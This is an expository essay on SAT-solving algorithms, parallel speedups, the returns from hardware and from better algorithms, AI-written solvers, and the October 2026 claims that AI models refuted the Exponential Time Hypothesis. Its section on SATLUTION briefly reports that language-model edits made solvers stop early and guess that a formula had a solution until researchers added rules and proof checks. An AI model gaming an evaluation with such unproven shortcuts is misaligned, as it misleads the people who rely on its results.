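*Software Alchemy* (2014) works out a similar case in statistics. Some calculations take time proportional to n² on n data points. Splitting the data into ten parts, analysing each separately and averaging the results gives a statistically equivalent answer, and each part takes a hundredth of the original time, so ten processors working in parallel finish a hundred times faster. But one processor handling the ten parts in turn would finish ten times faster, so the better method contributes a factor of ten and the extra processors contribute the other ten.

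A superlinear speedup therefore shows whoever runs the program that they can improve the sequential version. They can make that improvement only once, and after that a thousand processors are at most a thousand times as fast as one.

### Heavy-tailed running times and restarts

Many search programs make some choices at random, such as which variable to fix first, so their running time can vary enormously between runs on the same instance. *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search* (Gomes, Selman and Crato, 1997) found that this variation can follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extremely long runs are rare but too frequent to ignore. A longer study, *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000), examined the pattern in searches for satisfying assignments and for solutions to related puzzles. The distributions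 that best describe these running times can have an infinite mean.

Such long runs can arise when a bad early choice leads the program into a part of the tree that contains no solution, and it must search that whole part before it can go back. Suppose a dead end that extends one level deeper is half as likely but takes four times as long to search. Dead ends of each depth then contribute twice as much to the average running time as those one level shallower. If the tree had unlimited depth, the average would be infinite. In a finite tree, the deepest and rarest dead ends account for most of the average.

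Parallel runs avoid these dead ends because only one run has to be lucky. Consider a program that finishes in 1 second with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes a million seconds, which is about twelve days. Each processor runs its own copy with independent random choices, and all stop as soon as one finishes. The table compares this with a version in which every processor abandons its run after a second and starts again:

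| Processors | Average time without restarts | Speedup | Average time with restarts | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900,000 seconds | 1 | 10 seconds | 1 |
| 10 | 349,000 seconds | 2.6 | 1.5 seconds | 6.5 |
| 100 | 28 seconds | 32,700 | 1.0 seconds | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 seconds | 900,000 | 1.0 seconds | 10 |

Without restarts, ten processors give little speedup because there is still a 35 per cent chance that all ten runs are slow. With a hundred, that chance falls to about 1 in 38,000, and the speedup over one processor is about 32,700. But one processor with restarts needs an average of ten attempts, which take ten seconds, so it is faster than a hundred processors without restarts. If the hundred processors restart as well, they are only ten times as fast as the one, since no attempt can succeed in less than a second.

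Gomes, Selman and Crato found that random restarts remove the heavy tail from real searches too. Some of their evidence came from quasigroup completion, the puzzle of completing a partly filled grid so that every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. *Randomness and Structure* traces a widely used strategy of rapid restarts to the heavy tails found in this puzzle. On harder instances, Gomes and colleagues also found that a noticeable fraction of runs succeeded unusually quickly, which a program with frequent restarts can exploit.

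The best time to restart depends on the distribution of running times, which the user rarely knows. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman found a fixed schedule that works reasonably well for every distribution. It limits successive runs to 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 4 units of time, then repeats that pattern and adds a run of up to 8, and so on. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) states that if the best strategy for a known distribution takes an average time of ℓ, this schedule takes at most a constant multiple of ℓ log ℓ.

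If a run's chance of finishing in the next second doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted, a restart gains nothing, and p independent runs are exactly p times as fast as one. In practice each run also needs some minimum time, which reduces the speedup. With a minimum of 1 second and a random wait averaging 99 seconds after that, a hundred processors take about 2 seconds instead of 100, a speedup of only about 50. *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms* (Truchet et al., 2012) used the spread of running times on one processor to predict the speedup from many. Its predictions for a search program on three standard problems matched the measured speedups very well on up to a hundred processor cores. If every possible run on an instance is long, neither restarts nor extra copies can produce a short one.

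A portfolio applies the same principle to different programs instead of repeated runs of one. Suppose solver A takes 1 second on half of a firm's formulas and 1,000 seconds on the rest, while solver B does the opposite. Running both on two processors until one finishes always takes 1 second, about 500 times less than either solver's average. Alternating between them on one processor takes about 2 seconds.

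Many modern parallel SAT solvers, programs that look for satisfying assignments, run a portfolio of solvers that exchange clauses they have deduced from the formula. A clause found by one solver can spare the others part of their search, so the group may do less total work than one solver alone. This can produce a superlinear speedup even on a formula with no solution. But one processor could switch between the same solvers and pass the same clauses among them, so the simulation argument still applies if that processor has enough memory. Superlinear speedups are also by no means guaranteed on satisfiability problems. Grama and colleagues report runs of a simpler parallel tree search, on up to about a thousand processors, that achieved between 64 and 90 per cent of a linear speedup.

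### When more processors bring more memory

In 1986, *Parallel Computing* published two short papers, "Superlinear speedup of an efficient sequential algorithm is not possible", by Faber, Lubeck and White, and "Parallel efficiency can be greater than unity", by Parkinson. Smith cited both in a 1990 online discussion, *Superlinear speed-up*. The simulation argument supports the first title if all steps take the same time, but on real machines a step takes longer when the processor has to wait for data.

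Each processor normally has a small amount of fast memory, called a cache, and fetches anything that does not fit there from slower memory. Suppose a step takes 10 nanoseconds if its data is in the cache and 30 if it is not. If half of a program's data fits in one processor's cache and the program uses all of it equally often, an average step takes 20 nanoseconds. With two processors, each handles half the data, which fits entirely in its cache. Each processor then has half as many steps to perform, and each step takes 10 nanoseconds instead of 20, so the program runs four times as fast.

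A single processor with the original cache cannot match this by switching between the two processors' tasks, because it would still have to keep fetching data from slow memory. Adding the second processor also added a second cache, so the computer gained both processing power and fast memory. Dr. Dobb's, the magazine that published *Going Superlinear*, treats this and doing less work as separate ways to get a superlinear speedup.

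The speedup per processor stops growing once all the data is in fast memory. In the example, a third or fourth processor can at best increase the speed in proportion, to six or eight times that of the single processor. Even if the single processor had to fetch all its data from slow memory, p processors could be at most 3p times as fast, because a slow step takes only three times as long as a fast one. *A generalization of Amdahl's law and relative conditions of parallelism* describes a program on a Cray T3E supercomputer whose speedup was superlinear only up to a certain number of processors. *Software Alchemy* calls superlinear speedups from cache effects quite rare, and small when they occur.

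Memory can matter much more when a search cannot finish without it. Best-first search always expands the most promising position it has found so far, so it must store many positions. *Evaluation of a Simple, Scalable, Parallel Best-First Search Strategy* (2012) describes a program that stored them across many machines, with 10.5 terabytes of memory in total, and solved problems that needed terabytes. A single machine with too little memory would never finish the same search, so the speedup has no finite value. But the memory needed grows exponentially with the depth of the search. If the number of positions doubles at each level, a thousand times the memory lets the search go only ten levels deeper.

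## What a better algorithm gains compared with more hardware

When running time is exponential, faster hardware adds only a few variables to the largest formula an algorithm can solve, while a better algorithm can multiply the number of variables. An algorithm that takes c^n steps on a formula with n variables can solve formulas with up to log B / log c variables in B steps, so lowering c multiplies this limit by the same factor for every B.

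Replacing exhaustive search with an algorithm that takes 1.307^n steps multiplies the largest formula size that can be solved by log 2 / log 1.307, or about 2.6. Matching this with hardware alone would require raising the number of available steps to the power 2.6. For a budget of 10¹⁸ steps, that means a machine more than 10²⁸ times faster. The algorithm's speedup on a single formula also grows with the formula's size, from a factor of about 70 with 10 variables to 3 × 10¹⁸ with 100.

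### Schöning's random walk

In 1999, Uwe Schöning published an algorithm for 3-SAT that fits in three lines:

1. Set each variable to true or false by flipping a coin.
2. If every clause holds, stop. Otherwise, pick a clause that fails, choose one of its three variables at random, and switch its value.
3. Repeat step 2 up to 3n times. If this produces no solution, go back to step 1.

*A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) gives the algorithm's expected running time as (4/3)^n, ignoring polynomial factors. This figure follows from a short probability calculation.

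Suppose the formula has a solution, and let the distance be the number of variables whose current values differ from their values in the solution. All three literals in a failing clause are false. The solution makes at least one of them true, so at least one of the three variables has the wrong value. Switching one of the three at random therefore reduces the distance by 1 with probability at least 1/3, and otherwise increases it by 1.

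The walk can therefore drift away from the solution, but it may still reach it by luck. In the worst case, where the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, let q be the chance that the walk ever gets one step closer. With probability 1/3, it does so immediately. With probability 2/3, it moves one step further away and must then get two steps closer, which it does with probability q². This gives q = 1/3 + (2/3)q², whose solutions are ½ and 1. Since a walk that drifts away can't be certain of getting closer, q is ½. Starting from distance d, the walk has to get one step closer d times, so its chance of reaching the solution is (½)^d.

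Each variable starts with the right value half the time, which leaves the chance of success unchanged, and with the wrong value half the time, which halves it. The average factor per variable is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. The starting values are independent, so a run succeeds with a probability of about (¾)^n, and the algorithm needs about (4/3)^n runs on average. Limiting each run to 3n steps lowers the chance of success by only a polynomial factor, because the likeliest successful walk from a start with d wrong values takes 3d steps, 2d towards the solution and d away from it.

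If the formula has no solution, the algorithm must eventually stop without finding one. Stopping after 20 times the average number of runs leaves a chance of about two in a billion of missing a solution that exists. Grover's quantum search could reduce the number of runs to about (4/3)^(n/2), or 1.155^n.

### PPSZ and the current record

The best proven bounds for 3-SAT come from an algorithm called PPSZ, after Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane. It goes through the variables in a random order. At each one, it checks whether some small set of clauses, together with the values chosen so far, forces the variable to be true or false. If so, it sets the variable to that value, and otherwise it flips a coin. If the result isn't a solution, it starts again with a new order. A run finds a particular solution when every coin flip matches that solution, so the chance of finding it doubles with each variable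 that doesn't need a coin flip.

If a formula has exactly one solution, changing any variable x in that solution breaks some clause in which x supplies the only true literal. That clause forces x once its other two variables have their correct values. In a random order, x comes after both of them a third of the time, so on average at least a third of the variables are forced and the algorithm flips coins for the rest. This gives a running time of about 2^(2n/3), or 1.587^n, which is the guarantee for PPZ, an earlier algorithm by three of the same researchers.

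PPSZ does better because it can force x even when other variables in the clause come later, as long as the clauses already determine their values. Suppose each variable arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, and x arrives at time t. Let q be the chance that the information available at time t determines some other variable y. Either y has already arrived, with probability t, or it hasn't but the two other variables in its own critical clause are both determined, with probability (1 − t)q². So q = t + (1 − t)q², which gives q = t/(1 − t) for t below ½ and q = 1 after that. The clauses force x if both other variables in its clause are determined, which has probability q².

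Averaging q² over all arrival times gives 2 − 2 ln 2, or about 0.614. This calculation assumes that the variables in the chain of clauses are distinct, but the full proof shows that the bound holds even when some repeat. PPSZ therefore flips coins for about 0.386n variables, and its running time is about 2^(0.386n), or 1.307^n.

If a formula has many solutions, changing a variable may not break any clause, so the argument fails. For some years, the best algorithms for general formulas combined PPSZ with local search like Schöning's. In 2011 Timon Hertli proved that a slightly modified PPSZ achieves the same bound on every formula as on those with one solution. *Impatient PPSZ* (2021) describes the apparent difficulty with multiple solutions as an artefact of the earlier analysis.

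Progress since then has been tiny. Hansen, Kaplan, Zamir and Zwick improved the bound for formulas with one solution by biasing the coin flips according to the formula. Scheder (2022), in *PPSZ is better than you think*, proved that the original algorithm, with fair coins, also beats its classical bound. He considers orders in which certain variables tend to arrive early together, and subtracts a penalty for departing from a uniformly random order. Jiang and Cai refined his method in July 2026, lowering the base for general 3-SAT from 1.307031594 to 1.307031578. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the record, their preprint had not been peer reviewed by August.

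Jiang and Cai's improvement would halve the guaranteed running time only on formulas with more than 50 million variables. It doesn't make any program faster, because they changed only the analysis of the algorithm. Nobody knows the true worst-case running time of PPSZ. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT claimed in October 2026 would make all these bases obsolete if it were correct.

Ignoring polynomial factors, the algorithms compare as follows:

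| Algorithm | Steps at n = 100 | Variables with 10¹⁸ steps | Gain from 1,000 times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, 2^n | 10³⁰ | 59 | + 10 |
| PPZ, 1.587^n | 10²⁰ | 89 | + 15 |
| Schöning, 1.333^n | 3 × 10¹² | 144 | + 24 |
| PPSZ, 1.307^n | 4 × 10¹¹ | 154 | + 26 |

PPSZ needs fewer runs than Schöning's algorithm, but each run has to search for sets of clauses that force a variable. If every run took one step, at a billion steps per second, a formula with 100 variables would take Schöning's algorithm 52 minutes and PPSZ 7 minutes. But a formula with 400 clauses has more than ten million sets of three, and the proofs of PPSZ's running time may need larger sets. If this search made each PPSZ run ten million times slower than one of Schöning's, PPSZ would be faster only above about 800 variables, where both algorithms need more than 10⁹⁰ runs.

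### Solvers that learn from dead ends

Most practical SAT solvers use neither algorithm. In the early 1990s the dominant method was DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It sets one variable at a time, derives the other values that the clauses then force, and backtracks when a clause fails. Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, replaced it as the dominant method in the late 1990s. When a CDCL solver reaches a dead end, it also identifies a combination of values that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination.

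Suppose a formula contains the clauses (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) and (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z). The solver sets x to true, then sets twenty unrelated variables, then sets y to true. The first clause now forces z to be true and the second forces it to be false. The solver traces the conflict to x and y alone and adds the clause (¬x ∨ ¬y). It can then jump back over the twenty unrelated choices and set y to false. A plain backtracking search could run into the same conflict for each of the roughly one million combinations of those twenty variables.

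The new clause follows logically from the old ones, so it removes no solutions. Shorter clauses are more useful, because a clause with k literals rules out one in every 2^k assignments. A two-literal clause rules out a quarter of them, while a fifty-literal clause rules out about one in 10¹⁵. Clause learning therefore works well on formulas whose conflicts have short explanations. Formulas from hardware and software design often have this property, and modern solvers can handle such formulas with millions of variables.

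None of this improves the worst-case bound, and clause learning can still need exponentially many steps on some formulas. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) gives the example of large systems of parity constraints, which require the sum of some variables to be odd or to be even, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Suppose that x + y, y + z and x + z must all be odd. Their total is 2(x + y + z), which is even, but three odd numbers add up to an odd number, so there is no solution. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations to cancel variables, solves such systems in polynomial time, but it can't handle other kinds of constraints.

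### Old solvers on new computers, and new solvers on old ones

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, measured how much of the practical progress came from hardware. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on a 467 MHz Pentium III computer from 1999 and on a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the average number solved, with the range in brackets:

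| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 (37–73) | 80 (71–93) |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 (77–106) | 191 (188–195) |

Replacing only the computer increased the number of formulas solved by 27 on average, replacing only the solvers increased it by 41, and replacing both increased it by 138. Better algorithms and better hardware evidently reinforce each other, but the choice of formulas exaggerates the effect. Fichte and colleagues chose a set that one of the modern solvers could mostly solve on modern hardware, so modern solvers on modern hardware were bound to do well.

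The advantage of software over hardware is also less clear than the averages suggest. If we count the formulas that at least one of the three solvers could finish, the old solvers on the new computer tie with the new solvers on the old computer at 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware, but caution that other formulas or solvers might give a different result.

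The tests of Donald Knuth's programs compare methods more cleanly, because he wrote them all in the same style. His plain backtracking solver finished 6 formulas on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while his clause-learning solver went from 31 to 98. Twenty years of hardware progress therefore helped the clause-learning solver far more. However, simplifying the formulas beforehand raised the backtracking solver's score on the new computer to 45, so clause learning isn't the only way to benefit from faster hardware.

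*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares the speedups from better hardware and better solvers on two kinds of optimisation problem. A linear program asks for the best value of a linear quantity, such as total cost, subject to linear constraints, and can be solved in polynomial time. If some variables must be whole numbers, it becomes a mixed-integer program, which is NP-hard. Koch and colleagues ran the same old code on a Pentium III and a modern desktop computer, and estimated that the newer hardware was about 20 times faster. They then ran old and new solvers on the modern computer and took the fastest from each period on each instance. The new solvers were about 9 times faster on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs.

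The factor of 50 covers only instances that the old solvers could finish within 24 hours. Even on the modern computer, they couldn't finish 149 of the 240 instances in MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on those 149. Giving the old solvers twelve times as much computing, by raising the time limit from 2 hours to 24, let them finish only 14 more instances. By contrast, the old solvers could finish nearly all the linear programs that the new ones could, given enough time and memory.

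The measured speedup depends on the time limit and on how unfinished runs are counted. Koch and colleagues get a speedup of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit if each unfinished run counts as taking the full time limit. Heavier penalties for unfinished runs raise the speedup into the thousands. The factor of 50 isn't purely algorithmic, because the new solvers could use eight processor cores and most of the old ones could use only one. Developers had also tuned the new solvers on some of the test problems.

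The annual SAT Competition gives a more recent indication of how much extra hardware helps. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a news post by a research group that took part, reports that the winner of the 2026 main track solved 276 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds on one processor core. The group's own solver solved 300 with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. The 800-core run could use 32 times as much processor time as the main-track winner and solved 9 per cent more formulas, with a time limit one twenty-fifth as long. The programs and machines also differed, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of extra hardware.

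### Solvers written by AI systems

Large language models can now do some of the work of designing solvers. Early efforts gave them a small part of the program to improve. In AutoSAT, by Sun and colleagues, a language model rewrites the rules of thumb inside a clause-learning solver. The resulting solver beat MiniSat, a well-known older solver, on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, but beat the much stronger Kissat on only 4.

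Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, let language models edit a whole solver. Their system, SATLUTION, started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one model planned a change and another wrote the code. The system then compiled the new solver, ran it on 115 small formulas, and checked its solutions and proofs on larger ones. If the solver passed, 800 computers spent about an hour testing its speed on that competition's 400 formulas. The solvers improved quickly for the first five to ten cycles, then more slowly. The process ran for 70 cycles, so the speed tests alone may have used up to about 56,000 computer-hours.

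On the 2025 competition's formulas, which SATLUTION had not used, SATLUTION's best three solvers solved 347, 345 and 344. In the same tests, the competition's winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 and the runner-up 331, so SATLUTION's best solver solved about 4 per cent more than the winner. Yu and colleagues ran these tests themselves, and SATLUTION did not win the official competition. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports lower official scores for the same two competition programs, 327 and 321, which indicates that Yu and colleagues' hardware was somewhat more favourable. Yu and colleagues present their result as a victory over human-designed solvers, but Green, Le Goues and Brown report that AE-Kissat-MAB's developers had also used language models to improve it.

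The models needed a lot of supervision. In an early trial of 20 cycles without fixed rules, 7 failed and 8 produced much slower solvers. Some of the changes made the program stop early and guess that a formula had a solution. Yu and colleagues prevented this by writing rules against such shortcuts and rejecting any solver that gave an answer it couldn't prove.

In 2026, researchers extended this work to SMT solvers, which handle formulas that combine logic with arithmetic or other mathematical theories. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes a solver with no human-written code that solved nearly as many problems as the established solvers z3 and cvc5, though only for a single theory. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) reports that an AI-written solver for linear arithmetic beat OpenSMT, which won that category of the 2026 SMT competition. The comparison used OpenSMT's default settings, and the AI model may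 have reproduced code from existing solvers in its training data.

Tuning an existing solver has brought smaller gains. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents adjust the settings of cvc5. On problems not used in the tuning, with a limit of 24 seconds each, the adjusted version solved more than the official one in 10 of the competition's 13 divisions in 2026. The average gain across divisions was 7.8 per cent.

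Green, Le Goues and Brown got much larger gains by giving up generality. They divided a large collection of formulas into 189 families, each from a common source, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a separate solver for each family. The model could test its solver on 80 per cent of a family's formulas, and the researchers kept the rest for evaluation. On average, a solver took an hour and a half and cost $37 to produce. Including the time to check the answers, the solvers were about five times faster (geometric mean) than the best of four past competition winners on each family. On 14 per cent of families they were at least a hundred times faster.

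Many specialised solvers work by recovering the original problem from the clauses that encode it. One detects formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Each row can hold only one rook, so if there are more rooks than rows, the solver can prove without searching that the formula has no solution. This can gain far more than tuning a general solver, but it works only on formulas with that structure and does not lower the worst-case bound for 3-SAT.

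Green and colleagues also combined over a hundred early specialists into a general-purpose solver, which they say "won the SAT track" at the 2026 SAT Competition. The win was presumably in one of the AI sub-tracks. It can't have been the regular main-track prize, because under the rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers compete in their own sub-tracks and are not eligible for the regular prizes. SAtRes also lists a different program, satsuma-iter+kissat, as the main-track winner. On 36 per cent of the families, at least one of the four older general-purpose solvers was faster than the specialist for that family.

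## The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the claims that it is false

The base of the best proven running time for 3-SAT has fallen from 2 to about 1.307. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that the base cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had proved this conjecture false.

### What the hypothesis says

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the claim that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(εn) steps, up to a constant factor. The PPSZ algorithm takes about 2^(0.386n) steps. An algorithm that took 2^(0.1n) steps would be far faster but would not refute ETH, because ε could be 0.01.

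Refuting ETH requires beating a running time of 2^(εn) for every positive ε. One algorithm with an exponent of n/log n would do this, because 1/log n eventually falls below any fixed ε. A different algorithm for each ε would also be enough. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) distinguishes this original form of ETH from a "uniform" form, which rules out only a single algorithm that beats 2^(εn) for every ε. The algorithms announced in October would refute both forms.

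If ETH were true, it would limit the returns to hardware under every possible algorithm. If ε were 0.1, for example, no algorithm would let us keep adding more than ten variables (1/ε) each time the computing budget doubled.

ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would take fewer than 2^(εn) steps for every ε > 0 and large n, so ETH implies P ≠ NP. The reverse does not follow, because 3-SAT might take 2^√n steps, which is superpolynomial but subexponential.

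The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) goes further, with a claim about k-SAT, which allows clauses of up to k literals. Under SETH, for any base below 2, even 1.9999, there is some clause length k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in exponential time with that base.

SETH implies ETH because a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would also make k-SAT subexponential for every fixed k. The proof uses the sparsification lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane, which rewrites a k-SAT formula as a list of at most 2^(ηn) formulas, where η can be as small as we like. The original formula has a solution exactly when at least one formula on the list does. Each formula on the list has a number of clauses proportional to n. We can then use extra variables to split every long clause, so that (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) becomes (a ∨ b ∨ u) ∧ (¬u ∨ c ∨ d). The number of variables stays proportional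 to n, so the 3-SAT algorithm can solve each formula in subexponential time. Refuting ETH would therefore refute SETH, but would not by itself show that P = NP.

### What researchers built on it

P ≠ NP is too coarse an assumption for many questions about running time. For example, it doesn't rule out an algorithm that solves the Hamiltonian circuit problem in 2^(N^0.4) steps on networks of N points that can be drawn without crossing links, because that running time is superpolynomial. A known reduction turns a formula with a total of s variables and clauses into such a network with about s² points, so the algorithm would solve the formula in about 2^(s^0.8) steps. This would contradict ETH, since sparsification lets us assume that s is proportional to n, the number of variables.

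Assuming ETH, the same reduction shows that the exponent for this problem cannot grow more slowly than √N. The same lower bound holds for the travelling salesman problem when the cities are points in a plane and distances are measured in straight lines. Researchers proved hundreds of such bounds in fields including graph theory, databases and computational biology. When a known algorithm matched the bound, they had a reason to stop looking for a much faster one.

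Ryan Williams of MIT was a prominent sceptic of SETH. In an interview in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, he explains that other NP-complete problems already had algorithms faster than exhaustive search, and he saw no good reason why satisfiability with longer clauses should be an exception. Those problems included 3-SAT and subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. His attempts to refute SETH failed, but they gave him ideas that solved other problems, and he came to think that the hypothesis's usefulness hardly depended on whether it was true.

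This is an argument from analogy, and it bears more directly on SETH than on ETH. The faster algorithms for subset sum and 3-SAT still take exponential time, only with a smaller base, so they gave no particular reason to expect a subexponential algorithm.

### OpenAI's algorithm

OpenAI's paper, dated 17 October and revised on 25 October, describes an algorithm that counts the solutions of a k-SAT formula, for any fixed k. This also settles whether the formula has a solution, since the count is zero if it doesn't. The algorithm makes no random choices and needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, give its running time, ignoring polynomial factors, as

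2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the log log n disappears and the running time is 2^(O(n/√log n)). The O stands for an unstated constant in the exponent, which matters a great deal.

The paper contains two methods. Dias and Lima explain the one in its main text, which starts by writing the number of solutions as a sum. Each clause gets a score of 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. The product of all the clause scores is 1 for a solution and 0 for any other assignment, so adding these products over all 2^n assignments gives the number of solutions.

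The sum would take much less computation if the variables fell into groups with no clause linking them. With 100 variables in two groups of 50, we could count the solutions for each group and multiply the two counts, trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas generally don't split like this, because a large share of their clauses link different groups however we group the variables.

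OpenAI's algorithm gets around this by making the formula depend on an extra number, T. At T = 0 it is the original formula, and at certain other values of T it almost splits into groups. The sum is a polynomial in T, so the algorithm can calculate the sum at those values, reconstruct the polynomial, and evaluate it at T = 0.

Dias and Lima illustrate this with two clauses, (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z). Five of the eight assignments are solutions: the four in which y is true, and the one in which y is false and both x and z are true. They count true as 1 and false as 0, and replace y in the second clause with (1 − T)y + Tz. At T = 1 the second clause becomes (z ∨ z), which no longer mentions y. The variables x and y then form one group, with three solutions, and z forms another, with one, so the sum is 3 × 1 = 3. For other values of T the scores needn't be whole numbers, but they are still polynomials,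 and the sum is 5 − 2T. Its graph is a straight line, so the height and slope at one point determine the rest. At T = 1 the height is 3 and the slope is −2, so at T = 0 the height is 5, the correct count.

In a large formula, no single value of T cuts every link. Each group therefore has a few summaries, such as how many of its variables are true, and clauses in other groups may depend on the group only through these summaries. The algorithm goes through every combination of summary values and treats the groups as independent within each one. The polynomial also has a high degree, so the algorithm needs slopes, rates of change of slopes and so on at each point. These take a lot of computation, because the links return as soon as T moves away from the exact value that splits the formula.

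Smaller groups each take less time to count but require more summaries, and using fewer values of T requires more rates of change at each one. OpenAI's construction balances these tradeoffs with roughly √log n/(log log n)² groups. The work inside a group is exponential in the group's size, so the exponent of the running time is about n divided by the number of groups. The number of groups grows with n, though extremely slowly, so the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n. The other method, in an appendix, combines small tables of numbers along a network and gives the slightly better running time in the formula above.

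### Anthropic's algorithm

The algorithm in Anthropic's paper, dated 26 October, also counts solutions, and its running time has the same growth rate. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, gives the exponent as O(k²n log log n/√log n) for n variables and O(km/√log m) for m clauses.

The algorithm converts the formula into a network of K nodes in which every pair is linked. Each link carries a string of bits, and each node has a table that assigns a number to every combination of strings on its links. For each way of filling in all the strings, we multiply the K numbers that the tables give, and the answer is the sum of these products.

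Calculating this sum directly would take exponential time. Anthropic's algorithm gives each end of a link its own copy of the string and adds a test that the copies are equal. It then rewrites the product of these tests as a sum of positive and negative terms, chosen so that each term can be calculated in an order that takes less computation. After merging groups of nodes, it repeats the procedure on the smaller network.

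Each extra level of this procedure squares the number of nodes and multiplies the exponent by a constant factor, which is 1/√2 in the version that Majdoddin analyses. Two levels therefore halve the exponent and raise the number of nodes from K to K⁴, which multiplies log K by four. The exponent thus shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K, which produces the square root in the running time.

### What Lean and human reviewers have checked

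Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October and that the Lean proof checker accepted a formal version the next day. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the formal version proves a slightly weaker running-time bound than the paper does, but the bound is still enough to refute ETH. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Anthropic also published a Lean version of its own proof.

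Lean cannot check whether the final formal statement means what people take it to mean, so somebody has to read the formal definitions of 3-SAT and running time. This is far less work than checking the whole argument by hand.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are leading an independent review. They wrote that nobody should treat their participation as certification, and asked OpenAI for all its raw data. OpenAI agreed to release the data and to fund a conference on the result. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI's own mathematical advisory panel had recommended against giving selected people early access, because this creates unequal access, lets a company benefit from the reviewers' reputation and can bias the choice of reviewers.

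Papers that appeared in November still describe the result differently. Brunner and colleagues, most of them at MIT, state that ETH is false. Molter discusses what follows "if the reported bounds hold". Dias and Lima describe the OpenAI proof as under independent review and do not assess whether it is correct. None of these papers cites a verdict from the review group.

The evidence that ETH is false is nevertheless strong. Two companies reached the same conclusion with different algorithms, and both published formal proofs. Several people have also worked out how large a formula must be before the algorithms help. Majdoddin's reconstruction of Anthropic's procedure reproduces a figure that Stefan Szeider had calculated separately. This work is weaker support than it may appear, because Majdoddin developed and checked his paper with Anthropic's models, and because such calculations are not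 a review of the proof. The evidence still lacks two main things: a published human review of the whole argument, and confirmation of OpenAI's sharper running time, which Lean did not check.

### Returns under a subexponential running time

A refutation of ETH removes the ceiling on how many variables each doubling of the budget can add. To see how much this might be worth, suppose that an algorithm took exactly 2^(n/log₂ n) steps. This is an illustration, and nobody has claimed such an algorithm. It is also more generous than the new results, whose exponents are larger relative to n. The table compares it with some other running times, for budgets of 2⁶⁰ steps (about 10¹⁸) and twice that:

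| Running time | 2⁶⁰ steps | 2⁶¹ steps | Growth in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 60 | 61 | 1.7 per cent |
| 2^(n/log₂ n) | 545 | 556 | 2.0 per cent |
| 2^√n | 3,600 | 3,721 | 3.4 per cent |
| n³ | 1,048,576 | 1,321,122 | 26 per cent |
| n | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 100 per cent |

The hypothetical algorithm can handle formulas nine times as large as exhaustive search can, and doubling the budget adds 11 variables instead of 1. If returns were proportional, doubling it would add 545. Most of the benefit comes from having the algorithm, and additional hardware adds very little.

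The number of variables gained per doubling rises as the budget grows, but only slowly. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the algorithm could handle about 13,700 variables, and the next doubling would add about 15, or 0.1 per cent. The return is therefore even further from proportional than at 2⁶⁰ steps.

### Why the new algorithms have no practical use yet

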